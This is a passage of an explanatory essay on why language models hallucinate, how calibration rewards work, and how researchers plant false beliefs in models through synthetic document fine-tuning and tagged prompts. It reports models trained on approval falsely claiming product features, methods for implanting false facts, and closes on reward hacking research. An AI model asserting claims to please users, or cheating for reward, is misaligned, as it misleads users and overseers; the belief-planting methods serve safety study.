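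A cleverer design can't supply a general deadline either. Suppose a formula gave, for every statement and every margin, a day after which the price of the statement must stay within that margin of \$1 if the statement is provable. A computer could then take any statement and search simultaneously for a proof and for a missed deadline. If the statement is provable, the computer finds the proof. If it isn't, the price stays below \$1 by some fixed amount in the long run, so it misses a deadline and the computer finds that. The computer could therefore determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime". They offer it as an ideal to measure practical methods against, much as statisticians use Solomonoff's learner.

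## A language model asked for an obscure birthday

A logical inductor gives each possible value of an unpredictable digit of $\pi$ a probability of 10 per cent. A language model could similarly give each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365 when asked for the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data. But the user gets a sentence rather than a list of probabilities, and the sentence often contains a specific date.

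In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral thesis. Each gave a different plausible title and the wrong year, and two also named the wrong university.

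Researchers call confident, plausible but false statements like these hallucinations. They borrowed the word from psychiatry and use it loosely. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 14 bibliographic databases that found no consistent definition. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some hallucinations almost unavoidable, and that later training rewards models for guessing.

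### From writing valid statements to recognising them

A language model trained only on true text can still write false statements. Kalai and colleagues show why by comparing writing with the simpler task of recognising which statements are valid. Suppose that half the statements in a test come from the training text, which contains no errors, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible errors. The task is to label each statement as valid or as an error. They prove that anyone could use a language model that seldom writes errors to do this labelling well. So where the labelling is hard, the model must write errors.

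The method uses the probability that the model gives to each statement. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ the number of statements in each. The labeller accepts a statement as valid if the model's probability for it is above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") be the share of the test that this labeller gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ the probability that the model writes an error. Then

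$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

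The proof treats the labeller's two kinds of mistake separately. The labeller accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability of more than $1/|E|$. So if it accepts a tenth of all the errors, those errors make up more than a tenth of the model's output. The labeller can also reject valid statements. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 30 per cent of the training text, and $\delta$ is zero. The model then puts 30 per cent of its probability on rejected statements. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two amounts gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

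The bound can be very tight. Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the labeller rejects every date, including the correct one, and gets half the test wrong. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1-1/364$, or 99.725 per cent, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

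A learner is usually called calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the claims it holds at 70 per cent confidence are true. Requiring $\delta$ to be small is a much weaker condition, since it concerns a single threshold. Pretraining tends to meet it. If the model would predict text better with the probabilities of all the accepted statements multiplied by some common factor, and the rest adjusted to match, then training still has an easy improvement to make. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is exactly the rate at which such a change would alter the prediction error, so it should be near zero once training has found the best setting. They also reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that it was less so after reinforcement learning.

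A model can still avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting error-free text from memory. But either kind of model is bad at predicting text in general, and the bound implies that any error-free model is badly calibrated whenever the labelling is hard.

Labelling can be hard even when no information is missing. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. A likely reason is that the model receives the word in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out a chain of thought, spelled out the word and counted correctly. More training text about names and dates would do little to prevent such errors.

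### Birthdays that appear only once

Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model can know one only if it learned the date from its training text. To estimate how often a model lacks the date, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next butterfly has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. To see why, suppose the naturalist picks one of the 100 at random and treats it as the new arrival. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is one of the 20 whose species does not appear among the other 99.

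The equivalent for a language model is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples whose question the training text answers exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthday statements are singletons, about 20 per cent of new birthday questions will concern people whose dates the text never gave. A calibrated base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should therefore get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. The singletons indicate how many other birthdays are missing, but they needn't be among the errors themselves, because the model may have memorised them.

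For $N$ training examples, and with $E_c$ as the set of wrong answers to question $c$, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

The theorem gives an error rate of at least 18.9 per cent for a perfectly calibrated model with 364 wrong dates per person, a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20 per cent. With a million examples, the minimum falls to 7.7 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be no higher than about 20 per cent in the billion-example case, so the theorem cannot be made much stronger.

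The theorem assumes that each answer is random, is unrelated to the others, and can be written in only one way, and that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. It also assumes that the text is accurate, so any false dates in it would add to the errors. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents repeat it. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), draws the same contrast between one-off details, where errors are unavoidable, and recurring regularities such as grammar, where they can be avoided.

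### Why the guesses survive later training

Developers could use later training to teach a model to output "I don't know" in place of a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, and even a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance earns slightly more than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer with invented details.

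Some school exams deduct points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to do the same. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If $p$ is the probability of being right, the average score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, and "I don't know" still scores 0. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so the 30 per cent guess now scores $0.3-0.7\times3=-1.8$ on average. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The preprint proposes adding the rule to the tests that developers already compete on, since a separate test for hallucination would have little influence alongside dozens that reward guessing.

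The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of short factual questions that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its 2025 models on this test. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 3, o4-mini would average about $-2.0$ a question and the newer model about $-0.6$. Both would score below a program that always outputs "I don't know", which would get 0, although nobody had told either model about a penalty.

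These figures also count a little against the argument about tests. OpenAI released a model that declined half the questions while the tests still rewarded guessing, so a developer can resist the pressure from leaderboards. The argument that test scores perpetuate hallucinations relies mostly on the incentive to guess. The evidence is more direct for reinforcement learning, where the same scoring arithmetic changes the model's weights, because researchers have trained copies of one model under different scoring rules.

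### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Reinforcement learning then favours guessing for the same reason the tests do. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and added a reward term that depends on $q$.

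The term comes from the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between $q$ and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, so lower is better. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is lowest when $q=p$. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.21 on average if the stated confidence is 30 per cent, and 0.57 if it is 90 per cent. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, stating the true probability gives the best average score. If the rule used the plain difference instead of its square, the best confidence to report for a 30 per cent chance would be zero.

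A model could still do well on the Brier score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward for being correct. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports that probability, the average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. Some other proper scores would not work. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalty, and using it would give a 30 per cent guess with accurate confidence an average reward of about $-0.31$, less than the zero for a certainly wrong answer reported with zero confidence.

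Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it required facts from two of them. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs so that the model would see questions it couldn't reliably answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

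Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence. An error of 0.37 means the two differed by 37 percentage points on average.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Reward with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
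| Six other tests, average | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other tests, average | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| SimpleQA (one of the six) | Accuracy | 13.5% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| SimpleQA (one of the six) | Calibration error | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward, since instructing the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues rewarded the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the model output empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, as the theory predicts. They also tried giving half a point for "I don't know", which makes answering worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence. When they later asked that model for its confidence,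 the calibration error was 0.31, perhaps because the model had learned only whether an answer was more or less than 50 per cent likely to be right.

SimpleQA is the closest of these tests to the birthday question, and the results on it are much less impressive. The new reward cut the error by more than half, but the model's stated confidence was still 34 points out on average, on questions that it got right only 12 per cent of the time. The averages also hide a test of common sense on which the method did worse, with a calibration error of 0.30 with the Brier term, against 0.09 for the model trained only for correctness. The model trained only for correctness did better by luck, because it reported between 85 and 100 per cent confidence on every question in every test and happened to be right about 90 per cent of the time on this one.

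The Brier term doesn't stop a model from inventing a birthday either. The best response to the question about Kalai would be a date stated with about 0.3 per cent confidence. That is harmless if the user sees the confidence or the software hides low-confidence answers.

### Rewarding approval

Many chatbots are also trained with rewards that depend on what people like, and people like good news. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect in a simulated shop. The user wants a product with a feature such as a high-resolution screen but can see only the prices, while the assistant has a description of each product. The researchers wrote three descriptions of the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, with the feature present, absent or not mentioned. They compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

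Before this training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 per cent of cases where the feature was absent and 20.9 per cent of cases where the description didn't mention it. After the training, it made the claim in 67.9 and 84.5 per cent of those cases, respectively. More than 80 per cent of the trained model's responses got the top satisfaction rating.

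Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the products or just careless about what it claimed. They asked the model about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and took the probability of its answer as a measure of its internal belief. They then calculated the correlation $r$ between this belief and the claims the model made to users, and defined a "Bullshit Index" of $1-|r|$, using the word in Frankfurt's sense. A model that reports its beliefs has an $r$ near 1 and a consistent liar has an $r$ near $-1$, so both have an index near 0. The index is near 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated.

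The index rose by 0.285 after the training. The model asserted features much more often, especially when it had given them a low probability in the multiple-choice test. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly weakened the link between belief and assertion and did less damage to the beliefs themselves. The evidence points that way, but the "internal belief" is itself an answer to a multiple-choice question, and those answers may have been less affected only because the approval training did not reward pleasing answers in that format. A probe on the activations would be a more independent check, though probes have their own weaknesses.

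Training models on human approval doesn't always make them less truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback reduced how often models repeated conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise many of those as false, but they have no way to tell that an invented date for a stranger's birthday is wrong.

### A belief or a guess

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which suggests that it had no particular date stored. If it had stored 3 July, it would probably have given that date every time. A model that spreads its probability over the whole year represents the birthday about as well as its training data allows. The error arises when the software picks one date at random according to those probabilities and the chatbot presents it as an answer. On this reading, the date is a guess and doesn't reflect a false belief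 about the birthday.

Three attempts are few, and the test can also show that a model does hold a false belief. If a model gave 3 July in nine attempts out of ten, and also used that date to work out Kalai's age or star sign, it would have a state that represents the birthday wrongly and guides what it does. Some software detects hallucinations by asking a question repeatedly and flagging answers that vary in meaning. This method can catch guesses, but as Müller and colleagues point out, it cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong, so it misses false beliefs.

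A second possible false belief is that the model knew the birthday. The question asked for a date only if the model knew it, so giving any date implied that it did. Damani and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the model they trained only for correctness, stated confidence scored 0.50 on HotpotQA, no better than chance, but the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answers scored 0.72. The model's computations therefore contained some information about which answers were reliable, but its stated confidence did not reflect it. That looks more like a habit of reporting high confidence than a sincere mistake about what it knows.

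On SimpleQA, however, the word probabilities scored only 0.42 on the same measurement, slightly worse than chance. For obscure facts, this model's word probabilities gave no usable signal of whether an answer was a guess, so even a sincere report based on them would have misled the user.

### Whether models have to hallucinate

Several papers claim to prove that any model that a computer can run must hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) numbers all possible models and questions, then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. The paper also uses Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A model that answers all questions about whether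 programs stop must get infinitely many wrong.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can always abstain. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and it outputs "I don't know" whenever neither covers the question. The proofs establish that no model can answer every question correctly, but they don't rule out this system. The first proof counts any output other than the defined answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The second permits only the outputs 0 and 1. If a program could also output "I don't know", it could run another program for an hour, report that it stops if it does, and otherwise abstain. It would never be wrong, but it would leave many questions unanswered.

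A better objection is that abstaining can make a model useless. Kalai and colleagues mention two theoretical papers showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The database system avoids errors by producing only part of that range. A more useful model has to abstain selectively, which requires some internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. On obscure facts, the Qwen model's word probabilities did not provide that signal.

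The lower bound on errors also applies only to calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training can break this calibration, and must do so to remove the errors. Their framework also does not distinguish a harmless error from a dangerous one, or a biography with one false detail from one with twenty. Web search would find many birthdays missing from a model's weights, but when the search fails, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing.

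### Error rates in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures both accuracy and hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right. The website Live in the Future, a second-hand source, lists rates for three models from the first half of 2026: 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of all the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate applies only to the other 43 per cent.

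For GPT-5.5, this works out at wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all questions, and abstentions or partial answers on only about 6 per cent. The website gives rough accuracies of 57 per cent for the other two models as well, so a ranking by accuracy would show all three as level. If those figures are right, Gemini answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly and Claude about 15 per cent, and Claude abstained or answered only partially on about 28 per cent.

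## An invented fact trained into a model

Outsiders usually have to guess where a language model's wrong answer came from. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by training a false claim into a model on purpose, since they then know both the claim and the documents used to train it in. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims in *Believe It or Not*. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C), when the usual temperature is 350 °F (177 °C).

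Safety researchers might plant beliefs in a model to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, or to replace dangerous technical knowledge with plausible errors. Neither use works if the model merely repeats the claim when asked about it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, the extent to which a planted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining.

### Documents from an invented world

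Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The extra detail settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still last 365 days if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

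A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them once. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly \$80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, to predict the text of both. They normally trained a separate copy of the model for each claim.

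They compared this method with two cheaper ones. One was a prompt asserting the claim, which leaves the weights alone. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions and kept the most effective. The other was direct editing, which changes the weights by calculation instead of by training on documents. It relies on the idea that some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table. An activation $k$ that represents a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, goes into a weight matrix $W$, and out comes an activation that represents what the model has stored about it. The editor looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix such that

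$$(W+\Delta)k=v_{\text{new}},\qquad \Delta K_0=0,$$

where $v_{\text{new}}$ represents 450 °F and $K_0$ collects activations from 20,000 passages of Wikipedia. The second condition is there to protect everything else the model knows. Because the technique handles only short pairs of subject and object, the researchers had to break each account into single-sentence facts.

Researchers sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends.

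| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad government in Syria failed in December 2024 |

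The cake claim counts as egregious. Results for the last class are the hardest to interpret because even the original model often favoured the false version. The researchers had picked surprising events, such as the fall of Assad, so a story in which they never happened seemed more likely than the truth.

### Using the claim in other tasks

The tests of generality checked whether a model used a claim when nobody had asked about it directly. Some were practical tasks, which for the cake claim included writing code for a smart oven and building a web page with a sample recipe. Others were questions about a consequence of the claim, such as the safety rules on temperature in a commercial bakery. The most indirect tests required a rough numerical estimate, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens wear out at a different rate, so a model that believed the claim should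 reach a different figure. Claude 4 Sonnet classified each response as fitting the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses.

Models trained on synthetic documents and models given a persuasive prompt both used most of the claims in all three kinds of test, though both did worse on practical tasks involving egregious claims. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one detail of the account without producing a coherent belief. Supplying more rewordings of each fact didn't consistently help.

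A claim about financial markets shows the difference. In the invented account, traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, an effect that a fictitious Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018. Slocum and colleagues asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The model trained on documents listed the invented effect among the reasons for the programmes' growth and estimated \$66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the effect and estimated \$23 million. The edited model didn't mention it and estimated \$23.4 million. Each figure comes from a single response, so the gap may be due to chance. The appearance of the invented effect in a revenue estimate is better evidence, because the question didn't hint at the effect.

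The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This makes it unlikely that they had only memorised English sentences.

### Challenging the claim

A model that uses a claim might only be playing a role, and drop the claim under pressure. The robustness tests began with an ordinary open question and then made the conditions harder. In one, the model was told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The models trained on documents still believed the claim almost as much as before, while the prompted models believed it much less.

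The published responses about the Kansas vote are typical. About 59 per cent of voters rejected the amendment, but in the planted account it passed by 52 to 48. After the warning, the prompted model gave the true result. The model trained on documents repeated the invented margin and attributed it to "verified information".

In another test, researchers gave the model a passage containing the claim and asked what was false in it. Models trained on documents usually missed it unless the claim was egregious. In the Kansas case, the model raised a muddled objection about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then agreed that the amendment had passed.

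In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet challenged the model over four turns with contradictions that the claim implied. Models trained on documents mostly kept their position and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, whereas prompted models often gave in. The test may be easier than it sounds. In the published Kansas debate with the model trained on documents, the opponent objected that a four-point margin was too narrow for such sweeping legal effects, but never mentioned that the amendment had lost. A model with a true belief about a close vote could have answered most of those objections.

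Slocum and colleagues also pointed out to the models real facts that contradicted the claims. The models often replied vaguely that the matter was nuanced, without rejecting either the facts or the claims.

Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in planted claims either. The researchers planted six claims, including the one about cakes, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. They lengthened its reasoning by asking for up to 30 steps, by requesting more rigorous analysis, by telling it to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and by forcing it to fill an exact number of tokens. In one response the model wrote that 350 °F is common advice but still answered 450 °F. It switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases, and when the planted claim was plausible, it tended to switch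 from the true claim to the false one.

Slocum and colleagues tested reasoning up to 1,200 tokens, about 900 English words, because beyond that the model just repeated itself. The result covers only fairly short reasoning by a model from 2025. They suspect that training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question their existing beliefs, but accept that later training might change this.

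Belief in the planted claims did fall substantially when the researchers made it appear that the model had searched the web and received a full account of the truth. They then gave the original model a search result containing the false account. For most kinds of claim, it accepted the falsehood about as readily as the fine-tuned model had accepted the truth. So the true search result probably worked because the model accepts authoritative text in its context, not because the result revived the model's old knowledge. A web search can correct a planted belief only if the pages it returns are accurate.

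The models might still have been playing a role. To check, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that false claims were true. It gave the false answers to direct questions, but much less often when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. It also dropped many of the claims when a wrong answer would cause real harm. The models trained on documents were much more likely to keep giving the false answers under the same conditions, at least for subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff. This is good evidence against role-play for those two kinds of claim.

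### Looking inside the model

The remaining tests applied probes to the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one probe on true and false answers about ordinary subjects, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant, then applied it to the planted claims. A claim passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false.

All but the most egregious claims passed the probe, whether the model had learned them from documents or from a prompt. But the prompted models abandoned the same claims as soon as someone told them to think for themselves. This kind of probe therefore can't distinguish a deep belief from a temporary one created by a prompt.

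In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction in the activations that separates planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and also tested 20 topics they hadn't planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each topic. Without the planted truths, the probe could succeed just by recognising traces of machine-written text.

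This probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. By this measure, the model represented the missed claims the same way as true facts it had learned.

The model may have believed even the claims that the probe detected. The researchers found that a probe of this kind responded partly to how normal or surprising a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have been responding to their style.

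### Why basic science held out

The model with the planted inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that asserted the same law, it correctly identified the law as false.

They did not establish why, but the result fits a simple explanation. Pretraining text connects the inverse-square law to planets, tides, satellites and much else, and under an inverse-cube law planets couldn't keep stable orbits. About 20 million tokens of synthetic text can teach a new formula for solving problems without erasing all of those connections. The model then uses the new formula to solve a physics problem and the old knowledge when asked to find the mistake. On this account it has two conflicting states rather than one belief about gravity, so it fails the coherence requirement that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief.

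Belief in other egregious claims was similarly brittle. Models often gave the false answer to a direct question but usually rejected the claim when they saw the true and false accounts side by side.

Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well fine-tuning implanted the claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. Similarly, the coin learner using Bayes' rule needs more evidence to overturn a hypothesis that started with high odds.

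A model's existing knowledge therefore protects it best against the least dangerous false claims, such as a false law of gravity, which someone trying to mislead a model would be unlikely to choose. Models are much more likely to believe a false vote count or an invented property of concrete. Even the gravity claim could do harm, because a student who asked for help with a physics problem would get a wrong answer from a model that knew enough to spot the error. Asking for a separate critique gets the model to use that knowledge. This substantially reduced belief in egregious claims, and in some cases it worked better when the researchers attributed the text to a different model.

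In tests on models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, larger models believed the planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Before planting the claims, Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique, but this did not weaken the models' belief.

### Which documents teach best

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to find out what made them effective. The original set contradicted the invented account in places, supported it only vaguely and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the account greatly strengthened the model's belief, as did making them support it more directly. Making them look more realistic had much less effect.

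Belief was about equally strong whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, so it's hard to tell whether belief fell because the documents sounded less authoritative.

The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written when the researchers asked, yet it still learned from them. Even a notice stating that a document was false did little to stop it learning the more plausible claims. A person who suspected a document was fake would normally trust it less, so either the model doesn't make that judgement during training or the judgement doesn't affect what it learns.

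The variety of the documents affected how far the belief spread. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original account. Models trained on these paraphrases did much worse than the others on indirect questions but about as well on direct ones, so direct questions alone would not have revealed the difference. A claim that appears in recipes, equipment manuals and news stories seems to become connected to more of what the model knows.

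The model usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious claims. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment that reviewers skip over. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model gave the false answer to 80 per cent of open questions, compared with 50 per cent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

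### A model that accepts any claim in a tag

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims, put the relevant claim in the tags before each document, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict the documents. They then tested the model with claims left out of the training.

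They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 per cent of the time. The rate was 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000, so each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points.

Part of the initial jump comes from how the model attributes information. In a related experiment, the original model went along with the claim in 30 per cent of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent. Training therefore partly taught the model to stop giving its source, which isn't the same as believing the claim. Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the tags. Belief rose further, but they warn that training a model against a test makes the test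 less trustworthy.

For a more independent check, they used a tool that translates middle-layer activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false claim, and much rarer in the trained model. Still, the belief was weaker than one planted by training on that claim alone. The model was more likely to abandon a tagged claim when a user asked whether it was sure and then told it that authoritative references contradicted the claim.

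### Side effects

Fine-tuning on one subject can make a model bring up that subject where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents containing the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had performed very well in trials. Without precautions, the model mentioned Relyvrio even when a user asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web documents into the training data reduced this, as did adding a short tag to the start of each synthetic document, which taught the model to bring up the subject mainly when the tag was present. Even with these precautions, asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted claim.

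Sutradhar and Roger found a less obvious kind of damage. They gave models the sentence "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", with various names in place of Hogwarts, and measured $p(e)$, the probability that the model would continue by calling the entity $e$ real. They then calculated

$$\text{separation}=\overline{p(e)}_{\text{real}}-\overline{p(e)}_{\text{fictional}},$$

the average for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 fictional ones. A score of 1 means that the model separates them perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't separate them at all. Some of the fictional entities were famous, like Hogwarts. Others were new inventions, such as a river called the Ondari.

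Models trained in the usual way, on 10,000 documents about a single false claim, lost much of this separation, while the model trained on many claims with tags kept most of it. One possible reason is that training on thousands of documents that treat an invented thing as real also teaches a model, more generally, that unfamiliar or fictional things exist. With the tags, the model can learn to apply that lesson only to what the tags contain. These models had 8 billion weights, and the damage may be smaller in larger ones.

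Standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic showed no clear decline in any of the models. A developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed that a model had become worse at telling real rivers from imaginary ones.

### Beliefs that do not steer later training

A planted belief can pass the tests of belief depth and still not have the effect its designers want. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating on a task. Earlier researchers had found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests may go on to behave badly in unrelated situations, but that this spread mostly stops if the prompt during training describes the cheating as acceptable. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a belief planted beforehand would have the same effect.

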